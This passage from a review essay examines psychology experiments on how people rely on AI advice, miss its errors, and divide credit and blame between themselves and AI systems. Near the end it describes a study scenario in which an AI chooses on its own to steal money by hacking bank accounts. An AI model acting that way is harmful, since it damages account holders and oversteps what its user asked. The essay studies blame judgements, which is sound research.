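None of this requires self-extension, since an operator could regard the gauge monitor as someone else's machine and still miss its failures. The cockpit results also may not carry over to the analyst, because she can check a finished draft whenever she likes, whereas a gauge monitor fails at a particular moment.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on cognitive surrender, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in all. Participants solved seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

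Most participants could choose to consult a version of ChatGPT built into the questionnaire. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. Participants could then type any answer.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory, with 238 people who could use the AI and 121 who could not. Those who could use it consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they adopted its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80%. The table gives the share of puzzles that people solved in this experiment and in the third, which tested payment and feedback. It includes puzzles on which people chose not to consult the AI.

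| Group | No AI available | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by about 14 when it was wrong (Shaw and Nave report 15). People with access to the AI rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident.

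The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33%. People did not consult the AI more often under the limit, and they adopted its wrong answers at about the same rate with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). A combined analysis of all three experiments suggested that time pressure made people more likely to follow a wrong answer than to replace it with the right one, but the estimate was very imprecise. People under time pressure also more often replaced the AI's wrong answer with a different wrong one.

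In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received from the AI, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They were also slightly more likely to adopt its right answers, so they had not simply become more distrustful of the AI. Because these participants received both payment and feedback, the experiment does not show which of the two mattered.

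However, payment and feedback did not reduce the accuracy people lost when the AI was wrong. They raised unaided accuracy by 22 points but accuracy with a wrong AI by only 15, so the gap between the two grew from about 12 points to 19. Each person attempted only one puzzle without AI, so the unaided figures are less certain, but there is no sign that the gap narrowed.

### Adopting an answer "as one's own"

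Shaw and Nave describe surrender as people adopting the AI's judgement "as their own", which sounds like self-extension. In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave says people do this without recognising that the AI has taken over the decision. Yet the theory behind the experiments places AI "outside the self". Participants had no reason to confuse the AI's thinking with their own while solving the puzzles, since they had to open a chat to get its answer.

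The experiments neither varied nor measured how close people felt to the AI. They measured trust in AI, enjoyment of effortful thinking and, with a short timed test, reasoning ability. "As their own" therefore describes what people submitted, and the experiments do not show whether people also felt they had thought of it themselves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiments also did not test whether humanlike features cause surrender.

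The evidence for "minimal scrutiny" is also indirect. Shaw and Nave classify a trial as surrender if someone consulted the AI and gave its wrong answer, which happened on 73% of the trials where the AI was consulted and wrong. But the AI's wrong answer was the one people are most tempted to give anyway, so some participants may have consulted the AI only to confirm an answer they already had in mind.

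The randomised comparison gives a rough estimate of how often the AI caused wrong answers. In the first experiment, wrong AI answers lowered accuracy by 14 points across all puzzles, but participants consulted the AI on only 53% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong. If the AI affected only the puzzles on which they consulted it, it lowered accuracy on those by about 27 points. Participants adopted its wrong answer on 80% of those puzzles. In roughly a third of the cases where they adopted it, they would otherwise have been right, and in the rest they would probably have been wrong anyway.

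### When following the AI is reasonable

Adopting an answer without checking it can also be sensible. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because a system may be better at a task than the person using it. Suppose a woman solves 46% of such puzzles alone and has good reason to think that ChatGPT solves 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the AI will be right and she will be wrong on about 49% of puzzles (0.90 × 0.54), and the reverse will happen on about 5% (0.10 × 0.46). When they disagree, she should side with the AI unless she finds a flaw in its reasoning.

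Even the sabotaged AI helped participants. In the first experiment, when it was set to be right on half the puzzles, people with access to it solved 51% on average, compared with 46% for people without it. They would have done better still by telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but not by ignoring it.

The argument is weaker when checking is easy. Anyone can test the 10-cent answer by adding up the prices, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20 instead of $1.10. In the third experiment, people rejected more wrong answers with feedback, which suggests that some of them could have caught the errors all along. But feedback also gave them evidence that the AI was unreliable, and it is reasonable to rely less on an adviser after learning that it makes mistakes.

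Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out sensible reliance on the AI by using questions it nearly always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Without AI, they declined between 17% and 44% of the time, depending on the experiment and on whether money was at stake, compared with between 1% and 8% with AI. The result was much the same whether the AI's answer appeared automatically or people had to ask for it.

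In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants with no money at stake rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, but they answered 28% of questions correctly without AI and only 10% with it. Other participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Their answers would have lost them an average of about 1 cent per question without AI and 6 cents with it. These incentives led people to consult the AI a little less and to get more answers right when it was available, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

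Participants could have been delegating sensibly even though the advice was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the wrong advice rules this out, but whether it is sensible to follow an adviser depends on what a person has reason to believe about it. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. When the researchers put the same questions to several of the strongest chatbots then available, the chatbots were often right on all but the hardest. A participant used to those systems had reason to expect a right answer, and to stop saying "I don't know" once she had an answer from a source she thought reliable.

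Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked for the answer elsewhere, so the results do not show how much people checked. The experiments are better evidence that people fail to notice when they ask an AI about something outside the area where it is reliable. Someone who has used chatbots for work might have wondered whether one could correctly give the colour of a turtle in a little-known film.

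The engineering psychologist Neville Moray raised a similar objection to the cockpit experiments. He argued that an operator is complacent only if she checks a system less often than its failures warrant. Missing a failure doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who checks as often as she should will miss some. An experimenter who wants to show that people check an AI too little therefore has to tell them, or let them learn, how often it fails and the consequences of missing an error. The experimenter can then compare how often they check with how often they should.

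### Missing steps and radiologists' readings

AI output can be accurate but incomplete. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. Participants could use a plan written by ChatGPT, from which the researchers had removed one key step. The researchers warned participants that AI systems make mistakes and offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event.

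In the first experiment, 200 people chose whether to see the AI's plan. Those who were less confident in their own planning, or more confident in AI, asked for it more often. In the second, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would receive it. People who took or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the AI's text thoroughly and missed key information.

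The people who chose to use the AI may have been weaker planners who would have forgotten the step anyway, so this comparison is less reliable than a randomised one. But it shows a kind of error that rereading may not catch. To notice a missing step, people have to think of it themselves, and a long, orderly plan gives them little reason to try.

The second experiment, which used random assignment, also showed that receiving advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The researchers asked about confidence "in planning this event", which people had just done with help, so the rise in self-confidence doesn't necessarily mean that they mistook the AI's ability for their own.

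Professionals also adopt wrong advice on work they know well. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious mammograms looked after showing them ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the AI's was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. Attachment is unlikely to explain these errors, since the radiologists had encountered the supposed AI only in the experiment. The difference between the groups suggests that knowing the work matters more.

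Long use of AI might weaken that knowledge. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which suggests that doctors performed worse without AI after they had worked with it. The study did not test whether doctors caught the AI's mistakes, and an observational study cannot rule out other causes. If the decline is real, heavy users could miss more errors because they have become less skilled, and a researcher who noticed only that they were also attached to the system might blame the attachment.

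Doubt about one's own understanding can have a similar effect. In the first of three experiments, di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) found that people were more likely to accept an AI's suggestions blindly after their own way of making sense of a task unexpectedly failed. These people seem to treat the AI as a better source than themselves, which is closer to deference than to self-extension.

### Closeness to an AI and missed errors

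No published experiment appears to have varied or measured how much people experience an AI as part of themselves and then counted the errors they missed. Several have done part of this, either measuring how close people felt to an AI without giving them an error to catch, or making the AI more personal without measuring whether people checked its output.

The Inclusion of Other in the Self scale is a simple measure of closeness. People choose which of seven pairs of circles, from barely touching to almost completely overlapping, best represents their relationship with someone else. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used it for relationships with an AI, alongside a rating of whether the AI seemed more like a tool or a friend. The scale was designed for relationships between people, and someone could choose heavily overlapping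 circles for a close friend without ever mistaking the friend's judgement for their own. *AI-Mediated Self* uses the same circles to describe a range from AI that people keep separate to AI whose suggestions they can no longer distinguish from their own thoughts.

*The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) came closer by measuring a form of self-extension and reliance in the same people. Participants wrote with an AI assistant and rated whether it "sounded like I would write myself" and seemed made for people like them. The researchers defined reliance as the share of characters in the finished text that the AI wrote. That share is a poor measure of checking, because someone who lets the AI write a whole message and then verifies every word scores 1, while someone who types her own report and pastes in one wrong figure scores almost 0.

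Making an assistant more personal does not necessarily make people follow it more. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to decide whether to approve a budget for an imaginary city's flood barriers. Participants read the experts' recommendation, made a decision, then talked to an AI that argued against the experts. For some participants, the AI used analogies from their own job, studies or hobbies. Most people who had first approved the budget rejected it afterwards, and the tailored explanations made no detectable difference to how many did. The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive as measured by changes in confidence.

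This is weak evidence against an effect of self-extension, because an assistant that mentions a person's job may still not feel to her like part of herself. The researchers designed the task to have no correct answer, and neither side's arguments contained factual claims, so participants had no errors to find and changing their minds was not a mistake.

Customising an AI seems to have more effect on how people judge it. In *Psychological Ownership as a Boundary Condition in AI Recommendation* (2026), online shoppers found an AI's recommendations less credible than a person's, though giving the AI a name partly closed the gap. In a second experiment, customising the AI made people feel more that it was theirs, and when that feeling was strong they could rate it as more credible than a human adviser. The researchers also measured whether people intended to accept its recommendations. People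 have less reason to check advice they find credible, so this gives some support to the idea that people check an AI less when they feel it is theirs. However, the experiments didn't include any bad recommendations for people to detect.

Two findings from an experiment summarised in TWI Kreuzlingen's *trust in interactions with ai systems* point the other way. People could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most were willing to delegate to one that maximised the expected payoff, but clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to imitate their own choices, based on their earlier decisions. They were also more likely to abandon the imitating algorithm after winning nothing, which was not true of the payoff-maximising one. Winning nothing can be bad luck, so they were reacting to an outcome rather than catching an error, but they still showed no special loyalty to the algorithm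 that imitated them.

The other finding concerns chatbots that imitate their users to offer mental health support. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) reports that people examined these copies closely and noticed small discrepancies that others might have missed. People know how they themselves talk, so this vigilance may be limited to errors about oneself. The analyst might notice immediately that an AI trained on her reports had used a phrase she dislikes, but still not check the interest figure beside it.

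People might also assume that an AI agrees with them when it doesn't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that when participants were paid to predict an AI's choices in economic decisions, their predictions closely followed what they would have chosen themselves. Someone who believes that an AI would decide as she would has less reason to review its decisions. People can make this mistake without feeling that the AI is part of them, since they can also overestimate how much strangers agree with them.

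In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped develop agents to represent their preferences. The paper's subtitle raises the possibility that taking part in the design leads to too much trust. The interviewer told participants that the agent would answer survey questions, so that its answers could be compared with their own. This comparison shows where an agent misrepresents its owner. If owners also reviewed the agent's answers before seeing the comparison, researchers could count the misrepresentations they missed and test whether people who felt closer to their agents missed more.

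### Separating closeness from trust, effort and workload

Experimenters would have trouble making an AI feel like part of someone without changing anything else. Having the AI write in the first person does not reliably produce that feeling. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), an AI rewrote people's accounts of their troubles in their own voice, but many still regarded the result as advice from outside, and some felt that it was putting words in their mouths. Imitating the user's style is not reliable either. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), it increased psychological ownership of AI-assisted writing, but by less than the AI's help had reduced it. Draxler and her co-authors found that personalisation alone did not increase ownership.

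Methods that make people feel closer to an AI can also change how capable it seems. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that people felt closer to an AI when it was warmer and when it was more competent. If people checked a more competent AI less, the reason could be its apparent ability rather than their closeness to it.

The other explanations have better evidence, and workload has the strongest. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's participants missed failures when they had several tasks and caught them when they had one. The 30-second limit in Shaw and Nave's second experiment affected reliance less clearly, perhaps because having little time for one puzzle differs from having to watch several things at once.

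In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice. The odds of adopting a wrong answer were about three and a half times higher for each standard deviation of trust. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so people who had relied on the AI might have reported more trust to be consistent. People can also rely on AI for reasons other than trust. In the flood-barrier experiment, participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly relied on the assistant more without trusting it more, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload.

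*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an account in which people weigh the effort of a task against the benefit of doing it themselves. If so, payment should reduce reliance on bad advice. It did in the film experiments, and payment combined with feedback did in the puzzle experiments. In the pooled puzzle data, people who enjoy effortful thinking were also somewhat less affected by the AI's errors. But Shaw and Nave think effort is only part of the explanation. They suggest that a fluent, confident answer seems authoritative and so suppresses the doubt that would normally make someone stop and think.

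Self-extension could work through these explanations rather than compete with them. For example, the shopping experiments suggest that customising an AI makes it feel like one's own, and that this feeling makes it seem more credible. If credibility then led people to check less, a researcher who adjusted the results for trust would remove part of self-extension's effect and might wrongly conclude that it did not matter. If trust came first and made the AI feel like one's own, the same adjustment would be correct. A single questionnaire at the end of an experiment cannot show which came first.

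An experiment that varied both closeness and workload would be more informative. All participants would first see the same record of an AI's successes and failures. Some would then use a version they had customised, and others an identical version customised by a stranger. Half of each group would review the AI's output with nothing else to do, while the other half would also have messages to answer. If customising an AI only makes people forget to watch it, people who customised theirs should miss more errors than the others when busy, but about as many when not. If it makes them less willing to believe that their AI is wrong, they should miss more errors even with nothing else to do.

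## Experiments on who gets credit and blame

After the wrong interest figure costs the client money, the analyst, her employer and the client all have to decide who was responsible. Psychologists study such judgements by telling people that a joint effort succeeded or failed, then asking how much responsibility each party bears. In most experiments involving AI, people only imagine the events, and the AI is a teammate, an adviser or a tool. None of the experiments below varied whether people experienced an AI as part of themselves.

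### The self-serving gap

The self-serving gap gives the size of self-serving attribution:

self-serving gap = responsibility taken for success − responsibility taken for failure

Suppose the analyst rates her own responsibility from 0 to 100. If she regards the AI as a separate tool, she gives herself 70 when a report succeeds and 40 when it fails, a gap of 30. If she has come to regard the AI as part of herself, she gives herself 75 and 65, a gap of 10.

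In this invented example, her credit rises by 5 points and her blame by 25. If the AI is part of her, she can't treat its mistake as someone else's. But a gap of 10 could also come from ratings of 45 and 35, which would fit someone who thinks the AI does most of the work whether the result is good or bad. Researchers therefore need to report both ratings and the difference between them.

Self-extension could also lead the analyst to blame herself less. If criticism of the AI feels like criticism of her, she has a motive to defend them both, and might blame the vendor's latest update, the deadline or the confusing layout of the accounts. In consumer research, Weiss and Johar (2013) propose in *Egocentric Categorization and Product Judgment* that people class the products they own as part of themselves and so judge those products to have traits like their own. An analyst who thinks she is careful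 might then assume her AI is too, and look elsewhere for the cause of the error. Weiss and Johar studied traits such as masculinity, not blame. An experimenter who asked the analyst only to divide responsibility between herself and the AI would miss any blame she placed on the vendor or the deadline.

A gap can exist without anyone being mistaken. The analyst may have put more work into the reports that succeeded, and so deserve more credit for them. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by randomly assigning people to be told that they succeeded or failed, so that the two groups contributed equally on average. Even then, some of the gap may be reasonable. If someone knows that her half of a task went well but hasn't seen her partner's half, she has reason to suspect her partner when she learns that they failed.

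Researchers need a record of what each party did before they can call a particular judgement wrong. Keystroke records, for example, showed when typists had accepted blame for a program's errors. Even with such a record, the analyst may be right to take 65 points of responsibility for a figure she didn't produce, since she signed the report and had the accounts.

### Closeness to a partner

The idea that closeness narrows the gap comes from experiments on pairs of people. In *The Self-Serving Bias in Relational Context*, Sedikides, Campbell and colleagues (1998) gave pairs a joint task and told them that they had done well or badly. Members of distant pairs took credit for success and blamed their partner for failure, but members of close pairs did neither. The researchers had created the closeness by having strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions for nine minutes. They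 attribute the close pairs' more generous judgements at least partly to the good impression partners had formed of each other.

Campbell, Sedikides and colleagues (2000), in *Among friends?*, repeated the test with real friends. Half of the 128 students came with a friend, and the researchers paired the rest with strangers. Working in separate rooms, the students listed as many uses as they could for a brick and then for a candle. Regardless of what the students wrote, the researchers told each pair that its combined score was better than either 93% of scores or only 31%. Each student then privately rated who was responsible for the score, from 1 (the partner) to 10 (themselves).

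| Partner | After success | After failure | Self-serving gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 6.25 | 4.99 | 1.26 |
| Friend | 5.77 | 5.61 | 0.16 |

On a scale from 0 to 100, these gaps would be about 14 and 2 points. The researchers did not assign friendships at random, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. Friends also know more about each other's abilities, so they have less reason to suspect that a list they haven't seen is the weak one. The nine-minute conversations suggest that partners don't need to have known each other for long, but the conversations also gave them some information about each other.

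Friends took more responsibility for failure than strangers did, but less for success, as people do when they share an outcome with someone they like. Self-extension suggests that a person would instead take more responsibility for both, since she sees the AI's successes as hers too. Researchers can therefore use changes in credit to distinguish friendship from self-extension. If the credit the analyst takes falls from 70 to 60 as she grows closer to her AI, she is treating it as a friend, and if it rises to 75, she may be treating it as part of herself. The self-serving gap would narrow either way, provided the blame she takes rose enough.

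Youngme Moon applied the idea to computers in 2003. Online shoppers felt responsible for purchases that turned out well and blamed the computer for those that turned out badly, according to a summary of the experiment in the blog post *Buying boards (self-serving bias)* (2008). The title of Moon's article, *Don't Blame the Computer: When Self-Disclosure Moderates the Self-Serving Bias*, refers to a further finding that the bias depended on whether people had disclosed personal information to the computer. This resembles the nine-minute conversations and suggests that people can show a machine some of the generosity they show a partner. It does not suggest that they saw the computer as part of themselves, because people also confide in others they know are separate.

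People do not always blame technology for failure, even without such closeness. In *Causal attributions on service outcomes by self-service technology users*, students who imagined using self-service technology attributed good outcomes to themselves more than they did bad ones, as the self-serving account predicts. But *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* reports that users of Microsoft's software assistants did not consistently credit themselves and blame the assistant. How they divided responsibility depended on the kind of help the assistant gave.

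Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, used a real task, sending 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app introduced as an intelligent teammate. They then randomly told each student that she had ranked either first or 68th out of 74. The ranking did not significantly affect how much students attributed the outcome to themselves or to the app, although the result for themselves was close to significant. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured attribution indirectly, by asking students to rate whether they had felt in control of the game and whether the app had acted deliberately. A student who had felt fully in control could still think the app had sent her the wrong way.

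### Judging one's own wrongdoing more leniently

*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) argues that AI gives people an excuse that they accept from themselves but not from others. In three preregistered studies with 1,259 people in total, participants read short scenarios and rated how good or bad the person involved should feel, and how much praise or blame that person deserved, from −50 to 50.

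In the first study, 391 people imagined that either they or someone called Alex owned a self-driving Tesla. In one scenario, the owner had chosen an "Assertive" driving mode and the car hit a pedestrian. The average rating was −32.6 for oneself and −36.0 for Alex. In the other, the owner had chosen a "Chill" mode and the car stopped in time. The average rating was 16.3 for oneself and 14.6 for Alex. People also rated the car's agency slightly higher when it was theirs (3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.5 when it was Alex's). Dong and Bocian treat this as a sign that people gave their own car more responsibility. But the questions were about abilities such as sensing its surroundings, and someone might rate her own car's abilities highly out of pride.

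The differences in judgement were also small, at 3.4 points for the accident and 1.7 for the safe stop. The reported statistics imply that the analysis treated each participant's four ratings as if four different people had given them, which makes small differences seem more certain than they are.

The second study came closer to the analyst's situation because the AI only gave advice. The 587 participants imagined that they or someone called Riley had $10 to divide with a stranger and consulted Delphi, an AI that gives moral verdicts. In the selfish version, the person kept $8 after Delphi called that division either ethical or unethical.

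| Who kept $8 | After Delphi called it unethical | After Delphi called it ethical |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | −18.2 | −11.6 |
| Riley | −12.9 | −20.8 |

People judged themselves more leniently than they judged Riley only when the AI had approved the choice. They judged themselves more harshly when it had disapproved. Dong and Bocian conclude that people are lenient towards themselves when they can transfer some of the responsibility to an AI.

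This explanation fits the 6.6-point improvement in people's ratings of themselves, but not the 7.9-point fall in Riley's rating when the AI approved. If people simply refused to let Riley share blame with the AI, its approval should have made no difference to Riley's rating. Instead, they judged Riley more harshly, which accounts for more than half of the contrast between the two columns. They may have suspected Riley of asking an AI in order to get an excuse, a motive they wouldn't have suspected in themselves. The researchers also didn't ask participants how much responsibility Delphi bore. They varied whether Delphi approved of the choice and inferred from the ratings that people had shifted responsibility to it.

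The third study included a comparison without AI. Participants judged a man or a woman who kept $8, either after deciding alone or after Delphi had called the division ethical. With Delphi's approval, they rated someone of their own gender at −0.5 and someone of the other gender at −7.6. Without Delphi, the ratings were −9.9 and −8.6. The change in favouritism was statistically significant, although the published tests for the two conditions appear to have been swapped. Nobody in the study received advice from a human, so a friend's approval might have had the same effect.

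### Taking more blame with an AI teammate

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In four studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that handled loan applications at a bank. The second member was either a colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation found the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants or lending more than borrowers could repay. Participants used a slider to divide the responsibility between the two members.

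In all four studies, people gave the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. The fourth is the most useful here because it compared judgements of oneself with judgements of someone else. Some of its 601 participants imagined being on the team, while others read about someone called Jo. The table shows the average share of responsibility, out of 100, that participants gave to themselves or to Jo.

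| Who was on the team | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 55.64 | 45.30 |
| Jo | 64.10 | 55.08 |

People took about 10 points more responsibility when they worked with an AI than with a colleague. But they still assigned themselves less responsibility than they assigned Jo. The slider divided 100 points between the person being judged and the AI, so the AI received about 44 points when participants judged themselves and 36 when they judged Jo. This direct measure of responsibility shows the pattern that Dong and Bocian proposed.

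People treated a human teammate much the same way, however, giving a colleague about 55 points when they judged themselves and 45 when they judged Jo. The difference between self and other was 8 points with an AI and 10 with a human, which was not a significant difference, so Nyilasy and colleagues found no sign that people shift blame to an AI more readily than to a colleague. The two sets of results are compatible because people excuse themselves more than they excuse others, and they also hold a person more responsible when that person's teammate is an AI.

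| | Dong and Bocian | Nyilasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A self-driving car, or an AI adviser on dividing $10 | A bank team that made lending errors |
| Main comparison | Oneself or one's own group with others | An AI teammate with a human one |
| What people rated | How the person should feel, praise or blame, and the car's agency | Shares of responsibility |
| Outcomes | Good and bad | Bad only |
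| Control group | No AI, in the third study | A human teammate, in all four |
| Preregistered | Yes | No |

Nyilasy and colleagues studied only failures, so we can't calculate a self-serving gap (credit taken for success minus blame taken for failure) from their results. People with an AI teammate took about 56 points of responsibility for failure, and people with a human teammate took about 45. If, for example, they would have taken 66 and 55 points for success, the gap would be 10 in both cases. Working with an AI would then have made people feel more responsible without making them less self-serving.

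### Why people blame themselves for an AI's error

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people hold the human more responsible because they see an AI as following instructions and a human as free to question or override them. In the second study, people rated the human as much more autonomous than an AI teammate, and this accounted statistically for about 44% of the extra responsibility they gave the human. The researchers measured beliefs about autonomy in the same questionnaire as responsibility and did not vary them experimentally, so people may have rated the human as more autonomous partly to justify blaming them. Whether people thought the AI had a mind did not explain the effect.

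On this account, people blame themselves because they see the AI as a limited tool. A driver who takes responsibility for a crash does not usually feel that the car is part of her, so greater self-blame is poor evidence that people see the AI as part of themselves. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by describing the AI as having wide freedom to act. This should reduce self-blame if people blame themselves because the AI lacks autonomy, but it should matter less if they see the AI as part of themselves, much as people take responsibility for what they did on impulse.

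Nyilasy and colleagues consider an even split the right answer because the scenarios did not reveal which member had made the mistake and gave participants no reason to blame themselves. An even split makes sense for two colleagues with the same job and no further information, but it is less clearly right for a person and an AI, since employees usually have a duty to review what a system recommends and the bank cannot discipline the system. Someone who takes 56 points may be judging correctly that she had more power to prevent the error. In the first study, people with an AI teammate took only 48 points on average, slightly less than half.

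Participants also varied widely around these averages, especially when the teammate was an AI. In the first study, the standard deviation was 33 points with an AI teammate and 24 with a human one. In the second, where participants judged other people's serious errors, the figures were 23 with an AI and 11 with a human. People largely agreed on how to divide responsibility between two colleagues, but only some thought the person with an AI was almost wholly responsible. The analyst and her client could easily disagree in the same way without either being biased.

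Participants in both sets of studies had nothing to lose. They had not actually hit a pedestrian or turned away a borrower, and taking 56 points of responsibility on a slider had no consequences for them. *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias*, a meta-analysis by Campbell and Sedikides (1999), found that people are more self-serving when an outcome threatens their view of themselves. An analyst who might lose her job could therefore blame the AI more than these participants did. In the second study by Nyilasy and colleagues, it made no significant difference whether the team had falsified clients' finances or only misnumbered some files, but the participants were judging someone else, so the more serious error was no greater threat to them.

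### Onlookers' judgements of personalised AI

The analyst may care more about how her client and employer judge her than about how she judges herself. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest test of whether people judge a user differently when her AI is more like her. In a preregistered experiment, 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin had produced the post with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, with a model trained further on Robin's past writing, or without AI. The post turned out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

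The table shows how the ratings changed when Robin used the personalised model instead of the standard one.

| Country | Credit for a useful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | +14.3 | +1.8 |
| United States | +17.6 | −2.7 |
| Singapore | +17.6 | +3.7 |
| China | +5.1 | +5.3 |

The increase in credit was statistically significant in every country except China. The increase in blame was significant only in China, and not after the researchers adjusted for participants' experience with language models and attitudes to technology. In the other three countries, personalisation earned Robin more credit for success without clearly increasing the blame for failure. In the invented example, by contrast, the analyst's blame rose much more than her credit. If her colleagues judge as these participants did, learning that she trained the AI on her own work will lead them to give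 her more credit for a good report and about the same blame for a bad one.

Participants' written explanations suggest why. Some gave Robin credit because the personalised model drew on Robin's earlier work, and a few said that the post would not have existed without it. When the post was harmful, participants tended to say that Robin should have checked it. An American participant wrote that anyone who publishes something under their own name is responsible for it, however they made it. Robin skimmed the post in every version of the story, so on this view the type of AI should not affect the blame. Earp and colleagues present these comments as illustrations and did not formally analyse them.

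Participants may have given Robin more credit because they thought Robin had contributed more, through the years of writing that went into the model. They could think this without seeing the AI as part of Robin. An experimenter could test the difference by giving Robin a model trained on a stranger's writing that sounds exactly like Robin's. Robin should get as much extra credit as before if the likeness explains it, but little or none if the past work does.

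In the three countries with usable data, Robin received 12 to 25 points less credit for writing with a standard model than for writing without AI. A programming error spoiled the condition without AI in Singapore. With a personalised model, credit was 4 to 7 points lower than without AI in each of the three countries. These differences were not significant, but a small penalty is possible. British participants also blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for a harmful post written with either kind of AI than for one written without it. They may have thought that using AI and then only skimming the result was more careless than skimming one's own writing. Participants in the United States and China did not blame Robin significantly more or less when AI was used.

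Personalisation also affects credit for pictures. In *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty*, 774 British participants judged identical paintings that the researchers described as made by hand, with a standard image generator or with one personalised to the artist. Participants gave the artist more credit, and considered the artist more of an author, when the generator was described as personalised rather than standard, but they did not find the paintings more beautiful.

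### Onlookers' judgements of tools and agents

People can hold an AI partly responsible even while regarding it as a tool. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes an experiment in which Louis Longin and colleagues asked 940 people to judge a driver who had help from an AI assistant or from a navigation instrument without AI. Participants strongly agreed that the AI assistants were just tools, but still gave them some of the responsibility for what happened. They gave none to the instrument without AI. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the steering wheel.

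Participants gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver crashed. Bahador Bahrami, one of the researchers, suggests that people relax their standards when no harm results, which makes it easier to credit a machine than to blame one. A simpler reason may be that the assistant's task was to warn the driver, and the outcome depended on what the driver did next. An assistant that gives a good warning deserves some credit if the driver brakes and little blame if she doesn't. An AI that supplies a wrong interest figure has failed at its own task, so people might blame it more.

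Longin's experiment also shows that being a "tool" is not the same as being "part of the self". If participants had considered the assistant an extension of the driver, they should have given the driver all the responsibility, as they did with the ordinary instrument. Calling the device AI was apparently enough to make them treat it as a separate party, even when it helped only by vibrating the steering wheel.

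The user's share of the blame depends heavily on how much she left to the AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about an AI that steals money by hacking into bank accounts. In the second experiment, participants rated the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing the other.

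| What the user decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Only to make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither the goal nor the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Ratings of who had caused the loss followed the same pattern. These onlookers blamed the AI more than the user whenever the AI had chosen the method, whereas onlookers in the studies by Nyilasy and colleagues held the human mostly responsible. The results probably differ because Carro and Lagnado specified in their stories who had decided what, while Nyilasy and colleagues reported only that the team had made an error. When people don't know what happened inside a team, they seem to assume that the human was in charge.

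The analyst's case falls between the two. She set the goal and the AI produced the figure, as in the second row. But unlike the AI in the story, hers did not choose to do wrong. She also had a chance to check its work before anyone relied on it, which the user who asked for money did not.

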